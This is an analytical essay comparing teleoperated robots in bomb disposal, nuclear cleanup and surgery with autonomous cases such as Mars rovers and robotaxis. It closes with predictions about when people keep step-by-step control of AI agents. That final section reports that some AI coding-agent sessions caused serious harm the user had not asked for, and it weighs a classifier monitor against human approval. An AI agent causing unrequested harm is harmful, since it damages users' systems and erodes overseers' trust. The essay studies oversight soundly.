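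The weight limit constrained even the required functions. The backpack robot could weigh no more than 35 pounds, including 1.3 pounds for the autonomy module. An early proposal came to 42 pounds. The engineers considered removing the autonomy module's gyroscope, a sensor that measures turning, to save 0.3 pounds. They got the design under the limit by using carbon fibre in the module that drives the robot.

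Progress on the backpack robot was slow. NAVSEA's *AEODRS Increment One Enters Integration Phase* (2015) dates the approved requirement to March 2014 and the contract to August 2015. Seven companies supplied the modules, according to *Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, and an eighth, Northrop Grumman, had to make them work together. Defense Daily's *Navy Begins Source Selection For AEODRS as Air Force Backs Out* reports that the Air Force dropped out of this part of the programme to buy a commercial robot sooner. The Navy had hoped to introduce the backpack robot in fiscal 2018, but Unmanned Systems Technology's *Mesh Radio, WiFi Transceivers & Wireless Mesh Network Technology for Drones* was still describing the choice of its radio in 2020. Public sources do not make clear whether the robot ever reached ordinary disposal units.

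In January 2026, the Navy and Marines ordered T7s, remote-controlled robots that were already on sale and could lift about as much as the largest AEODRS robot was supposed to.

Britain bought its T7 bomb disposal robots first and investigated autonomy afterwards. The T7s replaced the Wheelbarrows, a line of robots that Miller had started in 1972. The Ministry of Defence ordered 56 T7s in 2017, raised the order to 122 in 2019 and received the last in 2021, according to Defense Advancement's *U.K. MoD Receives Final Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robot* (2021). DE&S, the ministry's purchasing organisation, names Major Lloyd Davies as the project's requirements manager. Shephard Media reports that he told a London conference that bomb disposal has "a real problem" with defining robots. This is understandable, since the next bomb may require something that nobody thought to specify.

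*Investigation, integration & demonstration of future remote EOD capability*, by the ministry's laboratory, Dstl, later set out what the laboratory wanted to add. It describes a robot whose operator controls most of what it does, while software handles preset arm poses, points the camera and stops the arm from hitting the robot's body. Dstl called future autonomy "not fully defined" and asked for a study of what the robot could take on and what would have to change for it to accept other companies' software. Dstl offered the work to a single supplier without competition.

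The same document includes an order for a demonstration of arms that attach to the robot's wrist. In February 2025, L3Harris (2025) announced that it had shown the ministry a T7 with two arms. The company also says its control system reduces operators' workload and task time by 20%, but a person still steers the robot.

### What became of "click and go"

The difficulty of fitting new devices to old robots seems to have held back an earlier aid, EOD Robot Operator Assist. The National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University developed it with money from the Navy's disposal technology division. The aid added a ring of small cameras, a laser range finder and a touch screen to a bomb disposal robot. In its "click and go" mode, the operator touched a target on the screen, and the robot planned a route and drove there while the operator watched and could take over.

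No public record seems to show that "click and go" entered service. The AEODRS requirement includes autonomous driving, so the Navy had not rejected the idea. The same Navy division managed the AEODRS programme and was responsible for its user requirements, so the people writing the requirement had good reason to know about the aid. But "click and go" needed access to the robot's controls, a new screen and power for its sensors, and Ryan lists closed interfaces, limited operator consoles and costly upgrades among the problems with the older robots. The Navy responded by designing a new family of robots that could accept such modules, which took many years.

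Purchasing therefore probably affected driving, where the software existed and the buyer wanted it, but it is much less likely to explain why technicians still control the gripper when a robot is working on a bomb.

Faster purchases are a partial test of this. During the Iraq war, the US Defense Department rushed three kinds of commercial robot to disposal teams without going through a programme like AEODRS, and technicians steered all of them. In *Fearless warriors*, Magnuson describes what five returning specialists told the manufacturers. One team had answered 500 calls in about half a year, and insurgents put rocks near bombs to slow the robots down. The specialists wanted fast robots that could climb kerbs and start immediately, because even 90 to 120 seconds to start up felt too long.

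The Navy office that runs AEODRS also bought an underwater disposal robot after trying out commercial models. Cassity (2024), in *Navy Explosive Ordnance Disposal Maritime Expeditionary Standoff Response Case History*, describes how users compared two models over several years and the Navy chose the VideoRay Defender. Buying this way was quicker, but the Defender is still remotely operated, because commercial makers were also selling robots that people steer. The Navy is now improving it with software that recognises targets, according to HigherGov's *Joint Service Explosive Ordnance Development*.

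### What the professions would lose or gain

Operators might also keep their jobs because their professions protect them. Surgeons train and examine other surgeons, and hospitals rely on their advice about who should be allowed to operate and which robots to buy. Surgeons could use that influence to keep out robots that threatened their income.

There is little sign that surgeons have done so. Orthopaedic surgeons use robots that cut bone by themselves, and a surgeon took part in the rabbit operations in Seoul. A surgeon who supervises a robot would presumably keep the patient and the fee. The threat would be greater if one surgeon could supervise several operations at once, or if hospitals let less qualified staff supervise. A better reason for surgeons to be cautious is that trainees learn by doing the routine parts of operations. If robots did those parts, fewer surgeons might be able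 to take over when something went wrong.

American police bomb technicians have a board of twelve voting members, NBSCAB, which has the final say on the profession's standards and advises the government on research. Bundy's *Ground Robotics in the Public Safety Market* lists what the board wanted for the country's 466 accredited squads in 2013. The profession's leaders were asking for some autonomy, since the list includes obstacle avoidance and kits to add it to existing robots. They also wanted three-dimensional views, grippers with force feedback and better radio links. The squads' existing robots broke down frequently. The board's top priority was preparing squads for vehicle bombs.

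A bomb disposal robot that drove itself would not replace many technicians, because they also have to work out what a device is, choose how to disable it and sometimes approach it themselves when the robot isn't delicate enough. In the US Air Force, the disposal division sets requirements for staff, training and equipment, according to CBRNE Central. Because the same people choose the robots and decide how many technicians the service needs, they could be reluctant to buy a robot that did replace technicians.

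Nuclear manipulator operators have less power over what their employers buy, and they may retire before software replaces them. The University of Birmingham's *The challenge*, written during the RoMaNS project, gives their average age in the UK as 55. Besides mechanical arms of 1960s design, some use Brokk machines, which the industry trusts because they are rugged. A Brokk operator may have to look through lead glass 1.6 metres thick and move each joint with its own switch, much as operators did with the arm that Goertz's group gave up in the 1940s.

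The Brokk machines described there have no sensors to measure their joint angles. A person can guide such an arm by eye, but software would need another way to determine the arm's position. To add even modest software assistance, a site would have to refit or replace the machine.

Existing buildings also help keep operators in control. Much remote handling is done in hot cells, which are shielded rooms with manipulators that pass through the wall. NS Energy describes a French computer-assisted manipulator, the MT200-TAO, that fits the same opening as the earlier mechanical model, so a site doesn't have to alter the wall. The operator can sit up to 150 metres away, but the arm still copies the operator's movements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Getting a handle on improved operation*, written by staff of a manipulator maker, describes an even smaller change. After decades with much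 the same handle, the company consulted ergonomics experts and designed one that is more comfortable and easier to replace.

Nuclear sites have so far mostly responded to an ageing workforce by looking for new operators, even though losing skills that take years to replace should give them a reason to automate. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Despite use of robots, we still need people to decommission nuclear sites* forecast a shortage of skilled people even though the total workforce would shrink. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments* points out that a site usually has only one or two copies of a given robot, so trainees have little chance to practise. The same paper suggests that virtual models and software assistance could let sites recruit operators with less experience. That would ease the shortage and reduce the pressure to automate.

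### How the makers earn their money

Intuitive earns most of its money after it delivers a robot, because hospitals have to keep buying instruments and accessories. These brought in about $6.02 billion in 2025, according to Intuitive. That is about $1,900 for each of the year's 3,153,000 da Vinci operations, or slightly less because the total includes instruments for Ion, the lung robot. In the second quarter of 2026, instruments and accessories made up 60% of Intuitive's revenue ($1.73 billion of $2.89 billion).

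Under this business model, the company earns more when surgeons do more operations with the robots they already have. Better cameras, force feedback and clearance for new kinds of operation all help, and none of them requires the software to decide where to cut. An autonomous function would need expensive evidence and could cause an accident that deters hospitals from using any of the company's robots.

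But the income depends on the number of operations, not on who controls the instruments, because a robot that operated by itself would also use up scissors and needle drivers. If a shortage of surgeons ever limited the number of operations, Intuitive would have a strong reason to automate some of the work. Its business model is therefore a better explanation for delaying automation than for never automating. A new competitor without this income to protect might be more willing to risk automation.

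The makers of bomb disposal and nuclear robots sell far fewer machines than Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot. American police squads had 1,189 robots in 2010, according to Bundy, and 543 of them were a single model, the Andros F-6A. A manipulator maker described in Nuclear Engineering International had installed about 7,800 arms in 22 countries over roughly seventy years, fewer than the number of da Vincis Intuitive had in place by June 2026.

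Suppose, for illustration, that developing and testing software for one autonomous function cost £20 million. That would be about £164,000 per robot across Britain's 122 T7s, but only about £1,700 across the 11,710 da Vincis. Small fleets also produce evidence slowly. *L3Harris T7™ and T4™*, a Shephard Media article sponsored by the maker, says that the British robots attend hundreds of incidents a year. At 500 a year, they would take 60 years to reach the 30,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

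Around 2013 Jorgen Pedersen, whose company RE2 made arms for AEODRS, told Army Technology that the big challenge for military robots was to perform well at low cost while budgets were falling. He expected two-armed disposal robots to have supervised autonomy within a decade. More than a decade later, the American services are still ordering one-armed robots that a person steers.

Nuclear cleanup has much more money. The University of Birmingham puts the British bill at up to £220 billion, and the part that needs robots could come to £44 billion. But the money pays for many different jobs. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments* explains that standard robots are unlikely to meet the needs of a given cell, so engineers often have to adapt a robot or build a new one. Software written for one job may need expensive changes before it can be used for the next.

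### What the operator costs

Replacing a person saves money only if the person can leave. Suppose a job costs C in total, the operator costs L, and the job still needs somebody who costs R after software takes over the steering. The saving, as a share of the total cost, is

(L − R) / C.

Suppose a bomb disposal team of four costs £80,000 a person each year and answers 100 calls a year. Forces News' *£140k Dragon Runner robot and Puma helicopters* gives the price of one small robot as £140,000, or £14,000 a year if it lasts ten years. If everything else costs £166,000 a year, the total is £500,000 a year, or £5,000 per call-out. The operator accounts for £800 of that and the robot for £140.

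Except for the robot's price, all figures in this example and the table are invented to illustrate the calculation. The taxi figures are based on an assumed 20 cars per remote assistant.

| | Bomb disposal call-out | Operation | Taxi ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost (C) | £5,000 | £10,000 | £15 |
| Operator, surgeon or driver (L) | £800 | £1,000 | £9 |
| Share of total | 16% | 10% | 60% |
| Person still needed (R) | £800 | £1,000 | £0.45 |
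| Saving | £0 | £0 | £8.55, or 57% |

Forces News describes a bomb disposal team in Cyprus that is always ready to leave within 30 minutes. The army pays its four members to be available, whether or not they are steering a robot. If software did the steering but the team still needed all four, the army would save nothing. Similarly, a surgeon who has to watch the robot and be ready to take over costs as much as one who steers it.

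More generous assumptions make little difference. If one surgeon could supervise three operations at once, the hospital would save two-thirds of £1,000, or about £670, on each operation, which is about 7% of its cost. But if an operating theatre costs £15 a minute and software makes a one-hour operation 41% longer, the margin by which SRT-H was slower than one surgeon, the extra time would cost about £370, more than half of the saving.

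A self-driving taxi saves no wages while it carries a safety driver. Taxi companies have paid these drivers for years because they expect to remove them eventually and then save more than half the cost of every ride. Hospitals and armies can't expect comparable savings. This doesn't prevent autonomy in surgery or bomb disposal, but it gives buyers little reason to pay for solving the problems of handling and proof unless they want something else, such as fewer injuries or faster work.

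### Whether shortages and cleanup bills have changed any decisions

Finishing nuclear cleanup sooner could save far more than cutting wages. If Britain spent £220 billion evenly over a century, it would spend £2.2 billion a year. Finishing a year early would save much less than that, because most of the work would still have to be done, but it would avoid a year of guarding and maintaining old buildings, which is expensive. The work is also dangerous, and the University of Birmingham estimates that without better robots, people in air-fed suits would have to enter contaminated areas a million times.

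These pressures have changed some decisions. Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean up* reports that some of the site's gloveboxes are up to 60 years old, and Sellafield has begun to fit gloveboxes with arms that workers steer remotely. Remote surgery can relieve a shortage of specialists, but a surgeon still controls the robot. Hospitals can't yet buy a robot that removes a gallbladder by itself, so it is impossible to tell whether those short of surgeons would do so. American defence buyers have been trying to speed up purchases for years, but the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, whose auditors work for Congress, found that the Department of Defense still struggles to deliver technology quickly.

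The strongest sign of movement towards autonomy comes from the nuclear industry. In 2017, the RoMaNS team operated an AI-controlled arm in a radioactive environment. In Reuters Events' *Quicker, cheaper decommissioning promised by rise of the robots*, Stolkin said the industry had considered the idea "absurd" when his team proposed it. The cost of cleanup had helped make the idea worth testing, but Stolkin still thought it might be ten years before a site used the technology.

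## Where machines did take over from operators

People have mostly kept control in bomb disposal, nuclear cleanup and surgery, so comparing only these three fields can't show why. Anything the three have in common will look like a cause. For example, a mistake can kill someone in each of them, but that doesn't show that high stakes keep people at the controls. If mistakes could kill in 90% of all the jobs that people could do with remote machines, and this had no effect on whether software takes over, someone who picked three jobs that people still control would find that mistakes could kill in all three about 73% of the time (0.9³).

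Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by their outcome and then looking for its cause. The earlier comparisons within fields, such as bone with soft tissue or army with police, partly avoid the problem. Adding cases in which machines took over is a better remedy. A single takeover where a condition was present would refute the claim that the condition always keeps people in control, but not the claim that it makes human control more likely. The cases below are also hand-picked, so counting them can't show how common such takeovers are.

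### Driving on Mars

Operators can't steer a Mars rover in real time. Mars is about 225 million kilometres away on average, so a command takes around 12.5 minutes to arrive and the resulting picture takes as long to come back. An operator who made 12 moves and waited to see the result of each would wait five hours in total. The delay ranges from roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way as the planets move, according to R&D World.

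This rules out teleoperation, but the rover still doesn't have to make its own decisions, because people on Earth can study its pictures, plan a safe path and send the whole path at once. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that NASA's Curiosity rover relied mostly on such instructions and covered only about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, compared with about 90% for its successor, Perseverance. Both rovers faced the same delay, so the delay can't explain the difference.

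A faster computer explains much of the Perseverance rover's progress on Mars. Earlier rovers often had to drive very slowly around rocks, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Just Completed A Marathon On Mars*. Perseverance has a second processor and a chip that speeds up its analysis of camera images. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that it has averaged 93 metres an hour when steering itself around obstacles and 82 when following a path sent from Earth. They also credit an operations plan that allows long drives between scientific stops. Perseverance passed Curiosity's total distance in May 2025, after a third as many Martian days.

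The 90% figure probably overstates how often the rover chooses its own route. In Maimone and colleagues' breakdown by driving mode, the rover covered 75% of its distance up to December 2025 in the mode that steers around obstacles. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth without reacting to obstacles. Maimone and colleagues don't explain why these figures differ from the 90%, but even 75% is a large change from Curiosity.

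People still take over on unusual ground. For two months in 2024, the Perseverance rover couldn't drive itself because the slopes exceeded its software's 16-degree limit or the rocks were too densely packed. Engineers had set that slope limit cautiously, based on how a Curiosity test rover performed in pure sand. They have since used simulations to revise such limits. Later that year, the rover reached ground so featureless that its cameras couldn't measure how far it had moved. The planners switched off the safety check that kept stopping it and had it confirm its movement only once every 20 metres.

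In December 2025, AI took over some of the planning that people on Earth do for NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, used orbital images and slope data to choose waypoints, the points on a route where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners usually place these no more than 100 metres apart. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

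Signal delay can't explain this step, because Claude did the work of planners who are on Earth. Verma, who also worked on the demonstration, hopes such tools will let rovers drive for kilometres while reducing operators' workload. The test covered only two drives, and people still decided whether to send each plan.

The rover's arm is a closer comparison to bomb disposal and nuclear work. It has the same delay as the wheels, but people still choose where it drills, inspect the rock in pictures and plan the movements. The rover carries out their commands and stops if the forces on the arm exceed a limit. In March 2025 scientists wanted to grind a patch on an uneven rock called Great Mountain, although its surface was outside the guidelines for the drill. The drill's supports slipped and the attempt failed. Such slips rarely endanger the rover, but recovery often takes a Martian day or more.

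Perseverance therefore operates much more autonomously when it drives than when it touches a rock. One likely reason is that contact is hard to predict. But choosing a rock is also a scientific decision, which people might want to keep making even if software could predict the drill's behavior perfectly.

### Drones that lose their signal

In Ukraine, both sides try to jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by the picture from its camera. The signal also tends to weaken as the drone descends towards its target, when the pilot needs it most. Some makers have therefore added software that keeps the drone heading for a target the pilot has already picked. Others have the drone trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, so the pilot can keep steering by hand.

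Designers clearly had reason to add autonomy here because links were being lost, but they also had reason to improve the links, much as TEPCO gave its rescue robot automatic cable winding and a backup radio. The autonomy is also limited, since a person usually still chooses the target. How well the guidance works is hard to judge, because manufacturers advertise its successes and armies don't reveal when it fails.

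The link may explain only part of the change, because the drones differ from bomb disposal robots in other ways too. When the guidance fails, the army often loses only a cheap drone, although the drone can kill the wrong person. An army at war can also try software it would reject in peacetime.

### Medical machines that work by themselves

Some medical machines do the physical work themselves, even though a doctor is nearby and delay isn't a problem. TSolution One, ROBODOC's successor, mills bone according to a plan the surgeon makes from a CT scan. *Beyond AI and robotics* (2024), a review of automation in spine surgery, notes that the robot can't tell one kind of tissue from another. The surgeon therefore has to clear a path to the bone first, then watches the milling and can stop it. The maker could demonstrate the robot's safety largely by showing that it follows the plan accurately.

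Most knee replacement robots leave the cutting to the surgeon. *FDA Approved Surgical Robots* (Surgical Robotics Technology, 2025) lists seven and describes only one, TSolution One, as milling bone autonomously. MAKO and similar robots already help surgeons cut accurately, so a robot that did the cutting itself would add less.

Bone is also harder to cut safely when something fragile lies behind it. *Beyond AI and robotics* describes an experimental robot that cut 40 vertebrae from four dead bodies. Its cuts were about 0.7 millimetres from the planned line on average, but only 81% counted as safe.

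AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue, is a better test of whether soft tissue has to be cut by a person. The surgeon uses live ultrasound to outline the tissue to remove, avoiding structures such as the muscle that controls urination. The robot then cuts inside the outline with a high-speed jet of water, to a depth of up to 2.4 centimetres, according to its maker, PROCEPT BioRobotics (2022). The surgeon can follow the cut on ultrasound and stop it. In a newer version, HYDROS, optional AI software suggests landmarks for the plan, according to Innolitics.

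AquaBeam avoids much of what makes bowel surgery difficult. The surgeon draws the outline shortly before the cut, so the tissue has little time to move. The robot only has to remove the tissue inside that outline and doesn't have to grasp anything or find a small duct.

The FDA first authorised AquaBeam through its De Novo procedure. The FDA's *AQUABEAM System* requires the labelling to summarise the clinical results, including harmful effects and any improvement in urinary symptoms. Later versions could take the easier 510(k) route, and the FDA (2026) cleared the latest on 23 June 2026 as substantially equivalent to an earlier device. The first authorisation of an autonomous function can therefore make later ones easier, at least for the same task.

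CyberKnife and similar radiation machines also carry out a plan that doctors have approved, and staff can switch them off. Before treating the patient, physicists can test the plan by delivering it to a test object and measuring the dose. These machines also did not have to outperform a skilled operator, because nobody could aim dozens of beams that precisely by hand.

A hair-harvesting robot makes more of its own choices. The doctor marks an area of the scalp and limits how much hair the robot can take. The robot then finds the follicles with its camera, selects them one by one and cuts them out with a small punch. The doctor can stop it at any time. A bad cut usually ruins only one graft out of hundreds, which probably made the robot much easier to approve than one that chooses which duct to cut.

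### Taxis without drivers

Robotaxis took over from human drivers even though a taxi driver, sitting inside the machine, has a better connection to it than a surgeon at a console. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

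Few autonomous machines have such a large safety record. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles amounts to about 182 crashes, while the human rate of 3.77 would have produced about 1,023 over the same distance. If crashes happen independently, chance would typically change a count of 182 by no more than about 26, so it can't explain the gap. The comparison also requires a good record of human driving, and bomb disposal has no similar record.

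*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded IIHS, supports Waymo's result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, and excludes duplicate reports and bumps too minor for most people to report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate was 4% higher than the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. The study still depended on Waymo for the mileage, which other companies don't disclose.

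Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its cars have had trouble there. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, and issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

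Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it had already tried to fix the same problem after similar incidents in May. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who warned that the software keeps changing and may no longer be the version that drove many of those miles. The cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week. California could therefore withdraw permission for the part of the job that lacked good evidence and let the cars keep doing the rest.

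Waymo's cars still get help from people. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A car's software requests help when it is uncertain what to do, and it can reject the answer. The assistants don't steer the cars. Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

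It isn't clear how often the cars request human help. Waymo and six other companies refused to tell a US senator, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. But Waymo's staffing limits how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. If each assistant helps one car at a time, the average ride can't get more than about 1.8 minutes of help, even if the assistants are always busy.

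Even brief remote help can affect safety. According to the senator's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. The car's software could have rejected the information but didn't.

The saving on drivers' wages gave companies a strong reason to pay for years of development. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. A robotaxi can also usually pull over when it can't handle a situation, but only if its software detects the problem, which evidently didn't happen in the cars that drove into closed lanes.

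### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with those where people kept control. A link is usable if a person could steer the machine over it without serious delay, and a target is predictable if somebody can find out enough about it before the machine acts. "Labour share" is roughly the share of the total cost that removing the operator would save. "Gatekeeping" is how much say the profession has over which machines may do its work. Most entries are rough judgements.

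| Case | Who controls the movement | Usable link | Predictable target | Repeatability | Labour share | Maker's liability | Gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb disposal | Person | Yes | No | Low | Low | Low to fairly high | Medium |
| Fukushima fuel debris | Person | Yes | No | Low | Unclear | Low | Weak |
| Fukushima fuel-pool crane | Person | Yes | Yes | Medium | Unclear | Low | Weak |
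| Soft-tissue surgery with the da Vinci | Person | Yes | No | High | Low | High | Strong |
| Most knee robots | Person, with guidance | Yes | Yes | High | Low | High | Strong |
| Mars rover, arm | Machine, following people's plan | No | Partly | Medium | Unclear | Low | Strong |
| Mars rover, driving | Mostly machine | No | Mostly | High | Unclear | Low | Strong |
| Jammed drones | Machine, near the target | No | Partly | High | Low | Low | Weak |
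| Bone milling | Machine | Yes | Yes | High | Low | High | Strong |
| Prostate water jet | Machine | Yes | Yes, on ultrasound | High | Low | High | Strong |
| Hair harvesting | Machine | Yes | Yes | High | Unclear | High | Strong |
| Radiation | Machine | Yes | Yes | High | Low | High | Strong |
| Robotaxis | Machine | Yes | Mostly | High | High | High | Weak |

Predictability and repetition best distinguish the jobs in which machines took over from those in which they didn't. Wherever a machine controls the movement, the target is at least partly predictable and the job repeats fairly often. Bomb disposal and fuel debris cleanup meet neither condition, while soft-tissue surgery is repeated often but has an unpredictable target. The two conditions aren't sufficient, since knee surgery meets both and most surgeons still move the tool themselves.

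Makers face a high risk of lawsuits in most of the fields where machines took over, so liability doesn't predict whether operators are replaced. Strong professions haven't prevented autonomy either. Doctors use all four kinds of autonomous medical machine, and NASA's own rover engineers keep extending what Perseverance can do without them.

A poor communication link prevents people from steering continuously, as on Mars, but machines can take over even when the link is good. The effect of labour's share of costs is harder to assess because that share is clearly high only for robotaxis. The medical machines show that autonomy doesn't require large savings on wages, but robotaxis alone aren't enough to show how much such savings help.

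In most of these cases, people also had a strong reason to replace the operator. Rovers and jammed drones had no usable link to one, taxi companies could save on wages, and radiation machines could do what no human hand could. Most knee surgeons don't have as strong a reason. This explanation is plausible but suspiciously easy to apply, since anyone can find a motive after a machine has succeeded. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict the next takeover.

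The table has too few cases to separate some of the conditions. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, but the table has only 13 rows, six of them medical and two from the same rover. A predictable target makes a job easier for software to do and the software easier to prove safe. A frequently repeated job supplies training data, safety evidence and customers, and any of these could explain the pattern. The harm from a mistake also ranges from a ruined hair to a death, and including it in the table would require still more cases.

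### Which causes matter most

For work that involves contact, the difficulty of handling unpredictable objects should rank first among the six causes. It explains why machines have taken over more of bone milling than of bowel surgery, and helps explain why they have taken over more of Perseverance's driving than of its arm work. It is also consistent with the experiments in which robots failed because tissue moved or a grip slipped.

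Proof of safety is the second most important cause, though its rank above the remaining causes is less certain because it overlaps so much with the first. It probably matters most in soft-tissue surgery and less in bomb disposal.

The communication link and institutional and financial factors come next. They affect how much anyone gains by replacing the operator. A failed link makes a large difference, but the link works well enough in most bomb disposal, nuclear and surgical jobs.

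Operator trust ranks fifth. The table omits it because nobody has measured it the same way across these fields, but the earlier evidence suggests that operators' distrust of robots is mostly justified. Maker liability ranks last, although it may still delay some products for soft-tissue surgery.

Institutions and money best explain why a technician still has to steer a bomb disposal robot across an ordinary car park to reach its work. Waymo's cars handle city traffic and Perseverance crosses rocky slopes, so technical difficulty can't be the reason. Rubble and stairs are harder, but the software for crossing a car park exists, and the armed forces have been slow to buy robots that use it.

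## What these cases predict about human control of AI

AI systems now write software, advise doctors and run experiments. This work doesn't require a robot, but the reasons people still operate robots by remote control also suggest where people will keep step-by-step control of AI, making or approving each action. People who give up that control can still set the goal, watch the work and stop it.

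### Four conditions for approving every step

People should keep step-by-step control of a machine if four conditions hold:

1. They can keep pace with it.
2. Nobody can undo a serious mistake.
3. Failures are too rare or too varied for anyone to measure how often they happen.
4. The person's time costs little compared with a mistake.

If any of these is false, step-by-step control should disappear wherever waiting for a person has serious drawbacks. It can continue where the drawbacks are minor, as it does when technicians steer bomb disposal robots across car parks.

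All four conditions hold for a technician about to fire a disruptor at a bomb. The last two don't hold for robotaxis, because Waymo can count crashes over millions of miles and a driver's wages would be a large part of the fare. But the conditions came from cases like these, so their fit here is weak evidence for them, and AI work is a fairer test.

The cost condition is easy to make precise. Suppose a fraction f of a machine's actions are harmful, each harmful action costs L, and a person who checks every action catches a share c of the harmful ones. If each check costs w, checking is worthwhile when

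f × c × L > w.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and someone who earns £60 an hour spends ten seconds checking each action, which costs about 17p. If they catch every harmful action, checking saves money when a harmful action costs more than about £1,700. If they catch only half, the harmful action would have to cost more than twice that.

The table applies the conditions to four kinds of AI work, some of which contain both routine steps and larger decisions.

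| Work | Conditions that fail | Prediction for step-by-step control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code on a copy of a program | All four | Disappears |
| Changing a live computer system | Few or none | Survives |
| Deciding on a medical treatment | Few or none | Survives |
| Blocking a routine cyberattack | Pace, irreversibility | Disappears |
| Shutting down a network during an attack | None, unless the attack is very fast | Survives, under pressure |
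| Running AI experiments | Pace, irreversibility, cost | Disappears |
| Releasing a new AI model | None | Survives |

### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by taking actions such as editing files and running programs. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

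Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they were watching for trouble instead of checking every step, although they may also have been giving it harder tasks. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

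Most mistakes were probably reversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that rate, irreversible actions could affect a large share of jobs. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 200 actions would include at least one about 80% of the time (1 − 0.992^200).

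In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code so that most individual users and small teams no longer have to approve each action the AI takes. In auto mode, a second piece of software checks every action and blocks those it classifies as risky. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the software blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

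The testers caught only six commands that the software missed, so adding a person to the software would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the earlier cost example, a person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions is worth paying if each harmful action costs more than about £12,000. If the software is also checking, that threshold rises to about £290,000. This helps explain why Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

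Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between users could explain part of the gap.

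The prediction gets the direction of change right but has three flaws. It doesn't explain why experienced users interrupt more. It is too optimistic about irreversible mistakes, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. It also doesn't predict when control will disappear. Users approved 97% of requests when manual approval was the default, so many had probably stopped reading them long before Anthropic changed that default.

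### Medicine, cyber defence and AI research

In medicine, official decisions have changed slowly, as predicted. Around 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did then, according to Prospect, a British magazine. The models haven't replaced the radiologists, though these figures don't measure how much the radiologists rely on them.

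One reason for caution is that medical software can fail in ways its tests don't reveal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could base its prediction on the doctor's diagnosis.

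Doctors' informal use of AI has grown much faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One of its writers, a doctor, describes typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI to look for problems. The doctor still makes the decision, so the prediction holds, but it doesn't account for the growing influence of advice that no hospital has tested.

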